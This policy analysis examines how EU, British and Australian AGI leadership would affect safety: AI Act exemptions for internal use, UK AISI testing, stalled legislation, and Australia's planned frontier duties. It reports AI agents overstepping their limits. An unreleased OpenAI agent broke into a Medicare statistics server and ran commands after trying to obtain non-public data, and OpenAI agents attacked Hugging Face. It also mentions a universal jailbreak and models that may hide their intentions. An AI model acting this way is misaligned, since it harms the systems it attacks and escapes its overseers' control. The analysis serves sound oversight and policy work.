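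Cases may also take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would stop companies from escaping punishment by stalling, but a fine in 2036 would do little to prevent an accident with an AGI built in 2030.

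Politics is another obstacle. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A penalty for OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar dispute. The EU could penalise a French company without risking American tariffs, though it would probably have to overcome opposition from the French government.

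### What the Omnibus changed

The EU has already softened parts of the Act. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also gave companies that build high-risk AI into regulated products an extra year, until August 2028.

The Omnibus left the duties for the most capable models in force and didn't delay the Commission's power to enforce them, so its delays did little to weaken protection against an out-of-control AGI. It also added a ban, from December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

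### Does the Act cover internal use?

The EU AI Act is weakest while a model is used only internally, and developers could use an AGI this way for months before selling it. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping at that stage, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains.

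Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, deals with internal use more directly. It says the duties shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The wording doesn't make clear whether the duties would apply if a developer used an unreleased AGI to write most of the code for the models it sells. Officials could argue that the AGI was essential to the developer's products, and the developer could reply that this was research, which the Act exempts.

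Despite these exemptions, the Code requires developers to consider risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Their promise to stop when risks are unacceptable covers development and use as well as sale. Their reports must also describe how they use a model to develop or test other AI models. But the Code is only a way to comply with the Act, so it can't extend the law to a model that never reaches the EU market.

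The attack on Hugging Face will be a useful test. Nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased research model, so OpenAI can point to the exemption. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could instead treat the incident as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also note that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That wording seems meant for planned trials, though, and OpenAI didn't plan for its agents to attack a real company.

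*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) offers a different reading, in which the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission's case for doing so would be strongest when a developer was preparing to sell the model in the EU, and much weaker when the developer intended to keep it private.

### What would a European leader add?

The research exemption applies equally to companies in Paris and San Francisco. If Mistral built an AGI and used it only internally, the AI Office might have no more right to inspect it than to inspect OpenAI's internal models. However, the EU could change the law, and a company with its staff and machines in Europe would have to obey. OpenAI could respond to the same change by keeping its unreleased models out of Europe.

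| Situation | American developer | European developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model on sale in the EU | The Act applies | The Act applies |
| Model offered only to selected companies outside the EU | The EU has to ask for access | The Act may not apply, but the home government can intervene |
| Unreleased model used inside the company | Mostly exempt, and hard to reach with a new law | Mostly exempt, but easy to reach with a new law |
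| Staff, offices and data centres | European authorities can reach only those in Europe | European authorities can reach most of them |

Officials would also find it easier to follow progress at the frontier, which Negele and colleagues found European governments knew too little about. Officials could learn a lot from a leading laboratory nearby by hiring its former staff, visiting its offices and listening to its whistleblowers.

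However, the EU has no police force to send into a data centre, and national security remains mainly the responsibility of each member state. If Mistral built AGI, France rather than the EU would have most of the powers of a home government, including emergency powers. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a secret French military project could avoid much of it.

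The other 26 members would still have some influence over France through EU courts, budgets and laws. They might be more willing than the French government to insist on safety, because they would share the danger of an accident but get less of the profit. An AGI under French control would therefore face more outside checks than one under American control, unless France treated it as a purely military matter.

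### Access to American models

The EU's experience with Anthropic's Mythos models shows why having a domestic developer would help. Anthropic released a preview of the first model only to selected organisations in April 2026, because it was so good at finding security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it within days. As of May, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its own hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

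In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Negotiations over the terms lasted months, and White House restrictions on foreign access complicated them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). In September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, which Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) says Anthropic had released to selected partners three months earlier. ENISA didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1.

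ENISA got OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, much sooner. It was testing the model about a week after the launch, according to Gouin-Peyrot (2026) in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. But the AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act's rules for these models, and the Commission's confirmation in September mentioned only ENISA. If the AI Office has no access of its own, it has to rely largely on what developers report.

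If a French developer had built Mythos, the American government couldn't have blocked European officials from testing it. Three months is also a long time at the frontier, almost half of China's average lag behind the US. A European lead would therefore help the EU most with models that developers don't sell openly.

### Do EU rules already spread around the world?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules through global markets the "Brussels effect". Companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make a separate product for each market. If this happens with AI, the EU can make AGI safer without building it.

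Some of the Code's requirements should spread easily beyond Europe, because a developer can't protect a model's weights from theft in Europe alone, and a test for dangerous biological knowledge gives the same result in every country. Developers can easily confine other measures to Europe, for example by labeling AI-generated images only for European users, or by delaying a release there while selling the model elsewhere.

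Some evidence suggests that the Code has influenced safety work outside the EU. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, thought the Code's safety chapter might help to shape expectations worldwide. The American evaluator METR based its sample document for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the Code and to a lesser extent on California's SB 53. In September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers covered by its own safety framework. The Code may have prompted this change, but DeepMind might have made it anyway.

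But signing the Code didn't stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from weakening their voluntary promises. California's law took effect five months after the EU's duties began, so it is hard to tell which caused later improvements. The Brussels effect seems to have standardised what developers document, but it seems to have had less influence on when they stop development.

Companies can also avoid the EU market. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, didn't allow people or companies based in the EU to use them directly. Withholding a model this way protects Europeans from some of the risk but does nothing for safety elsewhere, and a dangerous model could still be used to attack Europe from abroad. A European developer would find it much harder to avoid its home market.

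### Would the EU keep its rules if it led?

European governments have often tried to protect their own companies from the AI Act. During the negotiations in 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most general models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, also campaigned against strict rules. Parliament insisted on binding duties. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined executives from companies such as Airbus and ASML in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. Mistral signed the Code of Practice soon afterwards, so it evidently thought it could comply with the Code.

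The Omnibus followed a similar pattern. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* reports that the Commission proposed delays under growing pressure from business and lobby groups. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes how the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, then personally lobbied to exempt AI in regulated products entirely, with support from France and Italy. Germany has many manufacturers that would benefit from the exemption.

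The duties for frontier models may have survived because most of the companies they apply to are American, so few European politicians had a reason to fight for those companies. If a European company were about to build AGI, France or Germany might defend it as hard as Merz defended manufacturers. If that company were Mistral, the Commission would also be enforcing the law against a company in which the EU has a financial interest, since the EU's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led Mistral's latest funding round.

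Changing the Act would still be difficult, because it requires a majority in the European Parliament and the support of most member states. Many member states would have no frontier developer to protect. Some members of Parliament want tougher enforcement, including Axel Voss, a German ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Weak enforcement is therefore a more likely danger than repeal. The Commission could keep every rule but take years to open a case.

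The EU might also hesitate to slow down its own developer. The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided whether to strengthen regulation, partly because doing so would hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries didn't follow, according to Uuk. The harm would be greater if the EU also risked losing a lead in AGI development.

On the other hand, a lead would strengthen the EU's case for global rules. The EU supports a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, and it has raised the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN. Trump can currently dismiss this as an attempt to restrain American companies, but that would be harder if the EU had the best models and was offering to limit its own developer.

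## How would British leadership affect safety?

Britain has one of the world's best government teams for testing frontier models, but no law that makes developers cooperate with it. If a British company took the lead, Parliament could pass one within days. The government might be reluctant, though, because it would want to protect a valuable company and stay on good terms with the United States.

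### How Britain tests models

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes it as the world's first state-sponsored organisation to focus on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest. UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and several of its leaders used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. October's Budget gave it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

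UK AISI tests models before and after release. Some tests measure whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and in others, experts try to get round a model's safeguards. The institute also tests hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge that the simulated company network they used for Kimi K3 is easier to attack than a real one. The network has no defenders, models are not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route that works. A model that succeeds could probably attack a small, badly protected business, but it might fail against a bank.

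At least one developer has changed its safeguards because of these tests. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that British and American government testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique. The redesign was useful, but Anthropic could make it and keep selling the model. A developer would need much more goodwill to act on a problem that no safeguard could fix.

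### What a developer can refuse

At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In 2024, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the UK's AI Safety Institute had been unable to get some developers' models in time, and that a committee of MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access.

Cooperation has improved since then, as UK AISI's quick access to Anthropic's first Mythos model showed. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) said the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

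But developers can stop cooperating whenever they like. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that the voluntary system doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If UK AISI concluded that a new model was hiding its intentions, and the developer thought the test was flawed, the developer could release the model the next day. It could also deny the institute access to the models it uses only internally, which may be the most dangerous ones.

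UK AISI also has a reason to avoid criticising developers harshly in public, because it depends on their invitations to test models and might get the next one later or not at all. Parliament is supposed to watch for this kind of problem, but the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had asked the institute for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for an answer, and then got a date when its members were away.

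### The law that never arrived

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, it made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the planned bill would have made companies' voluntary safety promises legally binding and given UK AISI more independence from ministers.

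The government never introduced the bill. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to align with the new Trump administration. By April 2026 the government was defending a different approach. When an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". That makes sense for a medical chatbot, because a health regulator can supervise the hospitals that use it, but it works badly for an AGI that its developer uses only internally, because no regulator supervises that use.

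The July attack on Hugging Face renewed political attention to AI regulation. On September 7, the government promised Parliament a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but no frontier AI bill. A week later, a committee of MPs and peers called for one. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, British regulators can't test AI systems before release or stop a release that poses unacceptable risks. The committee wants a single AI regulator that could do both. It also wants the law to restrict AGI development, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. If Parliament applied that restriction strictly, no British company could legally lead in developing AGI.

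The government's language has become tougher since September. Narayan (2026), by then the minister for AI, told MPs on September 23 that the government was considering the "full range of potential interventions", and in October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He also told developers that they shouldn't release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks, but he had no power to stop them.

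In November the business committee proposed the strongest rules so far. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from UK AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could pause risky training and testing, block a release or suspend a service. These powers would apply while a developer is still building a model, so they would cover the internal use that the EU's AI Act mostly exempts.

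The prime minister, Andy Burnham, hasn't adopted this plan. On November 30 he told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" where it could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". He wants developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work, but for now he is asking them to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's help.

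### Which powers does the government already have?

Several existing or planned laws could reach an AI developer, although Parliament wrote most of them for other purposes.

| Law | What it lets the government do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Block a takeover or transfer of technology, or attach conditions | There has to be a transaction |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content | Ministers had made none by October 2026 |
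| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Set security rules for data centres and essential services | Parliament hasn't passed it yet |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Make emergency regulations, which can include requisitioning property | There has to be an emergency, and the regulations lapse after 30 days |

The National Security and Investment Act would be the most useful law for keeping a leading developer British. Ministers could use it to stop an American company from buying Ineffable Intelligence, for example. The Act also covers intellectual property. In 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a company in Beijing, so ministers could probably use it to block the sale of a model's weights to a foreign buyer. But they could not use it to stop a developer from training and releasing a dangerous model if the developer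 sold no part of itself.

The cyber bill would require regulated organisations to report serious attacks against them within 24 hours. If a British developer's agents broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report the attack, but the developer might not have to tell anyone. The Cabinet Office says the government will consider strengthening the bill to deal with loss of control and to get near misses reported.

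The government's strongest power is that it can get a new law through Parliament quickly. In April 2025, when the Chinese owner of British Steel was considering closing its blast furnaces in Scunthorpe, Parliament met on a Saturday and that day passed a law letting ministers direct how the company ran them. A prime minister with a majority could do the same to an AI developer much more easily than an American president could.

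### Google DeepMind as a test case

Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company, shows how much influence Britain has over a leading laboratory. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without extra safeguards could cause severe harm. A model might reach one if it could substantially help someone planning a cyberattack, for example. DeepMind tests whether each model is approaching a level and reviews its safeguards before release. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research. DeepMind wrote this policy itself and can weaken it.

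Google had made a more public promise in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted. It and 15 other companies agreed to publish information about their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what part governments played in testing them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later and detailed test results only at the end of April. Google explained the delay by saying that the first version was experimental, although the public could already use it. In August, 60 MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI had tested the model, but said it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

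Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't seem to have caused a disaster, so the delay did little direct harm. But the delay shows how weak the voluntary system is, even when the laboratory is in London. The government couldn't fine Google, because the Seoul promises have no legal force. It could have criticised the company publicly or given government contracts to its competitors, but it wanted Google's investment and access to its models. In December 2025, UK AISI and DeepMind signed an agreement to do more safety research together.

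British politicians have good access to DeepMind's leaders. MPs questioned the company in October 2026 about its work with UK AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In November Burnham asked Demis Hassabis, the company's chairman, what he was seeing in its research and how much the pace of progress worried him. Private conversations like this could give Britain an early warning of AGI if Hassabis is willing to share what he knows.

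A law like the one for British Steel would work less well against DeepMind, because Alphabet could move a model's weights to California before Parliament passed the law, whereas a blast furnace can't be moved out of Scunthorpe. A British-owned developer would find it harder to avoid such a law, because its directors, its main staff and the legal owner of its models would all be in Britain.

### Would Britain be strict with its own leader?

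The government would have financial reasons to be lenient. As an investor in Ineffable Intelligence, it would profit if the company built AGI. It also relies on help from the companies that UK AISI tests. It is spending £100 million on a new laboratory to defend against biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models in this work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. A government that depends on such gifts may hesitate to make new demands of the companies, though the credits don't prove that anyone has influenced a test result.

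American pressure is harder to measure. In February 2025, Britain joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, and a few days later it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name fitted the Trump administration's priorities much better. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes the change as a shift in strategy, with a new team working on criminal misuse and partners from defence and policing.

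The minister responsible told Parliament that the new name described what the institute had always done. The minister's statement, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), lists the dangers as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material, while other parts of government deal with bias and discrimination. Loss of control isn't on the list, which might suggest that the institute was giving up on it.

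The institute's later work suggests that it hasn't dropped the subject to please Washington. It launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The journalist Elizabeth Greenberg quotes the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warning that highly capable systems could act in ways "beyond our ability to control". In November 2026 the institute's directors gave the prime minister a similar warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, they believe, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

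American pressure therefore seems to have affected Britain's laws more than its research. The tests and the alignment work continued after the name change, but the government did not introduce the bill it had promised. The timing doesn't prove that American pressure was the cause, because ministers also wanted to attract investment.

A British lead would change who opposed a British law on frontier models. At present, such a law would mostly affect American companies, so the US has a reason to oppose it. If a British company were ahead, the US government might welcome a law that slowed it down, since American rivals could then catch up. The main opposition would come from the company, its investors and British politicians who were proud of it. A serious accident could overcome that opposition, but by then it might be too late for the law to help.

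Britain's advantage in testing may also shrink as models approach AGI. According to Head Topics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, the institute told Burnham in a letter that today's safety tests already have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on much more capable systems. A British AGI might pass every test UK AISI could devise and still be dangerous, so the government would need the legal power to stop a developer even when the testers had found nothing wrong.

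## How would Australian leadership affect safety?

Under the laws in force in December 2026, an Australian lead would do little for safety, because Australia has no binding rules specifically for frontier developers. The government plans to introduce some in 2027. But Australia is very unlikely to build AGI first, so its experience is more useful for showing how a country can influence AI it hosts and uses but doesn't make. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government found out only because OpenAI told it almost three months later.

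### How Australia dropped its AI rules and changed its mind

In 2024 Australia seemed to be heading for a law like the EU's. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI. That November a Senate committee asked for an AI law that would treat all general-purpose models as high-risk and hold their developers to stricter testing and transparency requirements, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*.

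The government then paused work on the guardrails when it published its National AI Plan in December 2025 (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). It chose to rely on existing laws and let each regulator deal with AI in its own sector (TimesLIVE, 2025, *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules*). Like Britain's approach, this leaves internal models without a regulator.

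Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed his approach in July 2026. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised legally binding Australian Standards for AI and a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department in *AI in Australia's interests*. Most of the details concerned electricity and water for data centres and copyright for artists. Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that the office would have no statutory powers, and opposition leader Angus Taylor called it more bureaucracy, according to SBS.

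Albanese had public opinion on his side. In a JWS Research poll in August, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, while 28% were conflicted and 10% were unsure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The poll covered AI in general, so it doesn't show which rules people want, and it was taken a month before Australians heard about the break-in.

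Parliament hasn't yet received the bill. Until it passes one, Australia's main AI policies are a voluntary safety standard and official guidance, as Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia's AI Future* explains.

### The AI Safety Institute

The Australian AI Safety Institute opened in early 2026 as part of the industry department. Its job is to monitor and test new AI systems, share what it learns, coordinate the government's response and give guidance on risks, according to Investor Daily's *Government launches national institute to oversee AI safety*. Australia was also a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

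No Australian law requires developers to give the institute their models. The government wants to make independent evaluation compulsory, with the institute assessing models and a new regulator enforcing the rules. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers would come from. A parliamentary inquiry has recommended more money for the institute, but experienced testers are scarce, and American developers can pay them far more.

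Separating the regulator from the institute is sensible because the industry minister is also responsible for attracting AI companies to Australia. If the institute found a serious problem with a model whose developer was about to build a large data centre, the minister would have a reason to play down the problem.

### The Medicare break-in

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, had an old website where researchers could look up statistics. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research public spending on medicine.

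Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. It then broke into the Medicare statistics website, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the website's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and ministers called the direct harm minor. But a malicious attacker with the same access might have done much more.

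OpenAI had recorded the break-in by August 12, while reviewing billions of old agent runs. OpenAI said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At 2:42 am on September 10, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public and checks once a day.

Staff saw the email the following afternoon, and four days later they confirmed the flaw and took the website offline. On September 19 an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether anyone had involved the AI Safety Institute. Nobody had, and the adviser suggested doing so soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute and the prime minister's office both heard about the break-in that day, and Albanese announced it on September 24.

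| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the break-in | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI knows but doesn't tell Australia | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| Services Australia finds the email, confirms the flaw and closes the website | September 10 to 15 | 5 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute don't know | September 15 to 19 | 4 |
| The public doesn't know | September 19 to 24 | 5 |

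A law requiring companies to report incidents would have shortened only the second stage. With a 72-hour deadline, Australia would have heard by about August 15, but the website would still have been vulnerable for the eight weeks after the break-in. Shortening the first stage would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents better or Services Australia to notice the intruder itself.

Government statements weren't completely reliable either. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's visits to three other government websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website.

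### What Australia could and couldn't make OpenAI do

On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to attend. Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI was by then spending over $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 chips to search 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Australia couldn't have done this search itself, because OpenAI holds the records. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no break-ins at Australian government websites. The Australian government could do little to check this, whereas American investigators could have subpoenaed the records.

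Public embarrassment did lead to some improvement. OpenAI told the inquiry that it now monitors models in real time during training and notifies victims before it fully understands an incident. It had reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Australia also didn't use all the power it had. Its law prohibits breaking into computers, but in November the federal police said they hadn't received a formal report of a crime and weren't investigating. The government was the victim, so it could have reported the break-in. Albanese avoided a direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prosecutors might have struggled to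 prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, but the government also wants OpenAI's investment.

### The rules planned for 2027

On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its own review of the break-in and announced six duties for frontier companies. They would have to:

- keep their models secure throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
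- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents rapidly
- publish safety frameworks
- follow updated standards as technology changes

The announcement left out the size of the fines, the deadline for reports and the definition of a frontier company, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

The EU and California already have binding rules, so Albanese exaggerates when he calls Australia a "first mover". But the Australian plan could go further than the EU's AI Act, which mostly exempts internal models. The plan's duties would apply to any frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, and would cover all stages of development. If Parliament writes the law that way, OpenAI would have to follow it even for unreleased models like the one that broke into the Medicare website, in order to keep selling ChatGPT in Australia.

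The government is also considering a new crime of "failure to prevent" harm. A company would be guilty if its model caused harm that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone intended the harm, so the offence would suit cases involving AI agents. However, the threat of prosecution could discourage companies from volunteering information like OpenAI's email, without which there might have been nothing to prosecute.

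The inquiry's final report, published in late November, suggested a partial solution. Under the proposal, regulators couldn't use the information in a company's compulsory incident report to punish it, but they could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). This would protect honest companies, but it would also help careless ones when the only evidence against them was in their own report.

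The inquiry also calls for evaluators with "employee-like access" to work inside frontier laboratories. Companies that train their models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of safety institutes. Australia would then need fewer testers of its own, but this works only if other governments have good access and share what they find. America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute still depend on developers' cooperation.

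### Which levers does a host country have?

Data centres are Australia's most obvious way to influence AI safety. The government hopes companies will train models in Australia because it expects this to give officials more "access and influence". An Australian inquiry proposed that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of training them there, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The inquiry also proposed licensing large data centres, which could let the government attach safety conditions.

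Australia has this leverage only over companies that choose to operate there. AI companies see Australia's copyright law as a barrier to training there, and the government has refused to create an exception for them. If OpenAI uses its Sydney data centre only to run finished models, a condition on training won't apply to it. Australia could cut off a data centre's electricity in an emergency, but a developer with a copy of the weights abroad could continue there.

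Australia can impose larger fines under its online safety law than the EU can under its rules for frontier models. In November, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law, which covers AI chatbots and social media, including those run by foreign companies. Companies must assess the risks of their services in writing at least once a year. The maximum fine is 5% of worldwide turnover or A$109.2 million (about $72 million), whichever is higher (Goel, 2026, *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*).

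For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, a 5% fine would be $2.5 billion. If it earned 2% of its revenue in Australia, or $1 billion a year, the fine would equal two and a half years of Australian sales, and the company might prefer to leave the country. The value of a small country's market to a company therefore limits how much influence the country can gain by threatening large fines.

The law also targets harms such as child sexual exploitation, encouragement of terrorism and addictive design, rather than the main dangers from AGI. It would do little about an agent that broke into a website while its developer was testing it. It may not take effect until December 2027, according to Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026).

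Without a new law, the Australian government could use procurement to promote safety by refusing to buy from any developer that doesn't allow independent evaluation of its internal models. Losing Australia's contracts alone would matter little to OpenAI financially, but the company would find it harder to ignore the same terms from several allied governments.

Albanese counts minerals, land and energy among Australia's strengths, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*. Withholding minerals would be a clumsy way to promote AI safety. Ore passes through many companies before any of it ends up in a chip, so most of the buyers hurt would have nothing to do with AGI.

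Alliances are more promising. *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge*, in The Straits Times, reports that Foreign Minister Penny Wong, in a speech prepared for November 24, said Australia wanted an AI race that "does not reward speed over prudence" and compared this with the country's earlier work on nuclear non-proliferation. Australia could cite the Medicare case in diplomatic talks as evidence of what a poorly controlled agent can do to another country. But friendship with the US doesn't guarantee access to American models, as the June order against Anthropic showed.

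### If the leading developer were Australian

If the developer were based in Australia, the government could search its records directly, which it couldn't do in the Medicare case, and could prosecute its directors without asking another country to extradite them. The developer also couldn't avoid the planned duties by giving up its Australian customers.

However, none of the six duties would require a developer to get the government's permission to train or release a model. If evaluators found that an AGI was deceiving its developer, the regulator could presumably fine the company for managing the risk badly, but it might not be able to stop the company from using the model unless Parliament added that power. Until the new law takes effect, an Australian developer would have fewer binding duties on catastrophic risk than one in California.

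The government might also be more lenient. It hesitated to pursue an American company that had broken into a government website, and it would have more to lose by punishing an Australian one that had become the country's most valuable company. The bipartisan inquiry gives some reason for optimism, because opposition members helped write its demands for stricter oversight.

An Australian developer would almost certainly use American-designed chips, so the US government could limit its growth by refusing export licences. This would give the US government strong influence over an Australian AGI, and it might use that influence to demand access to the model rather than more safety testing.
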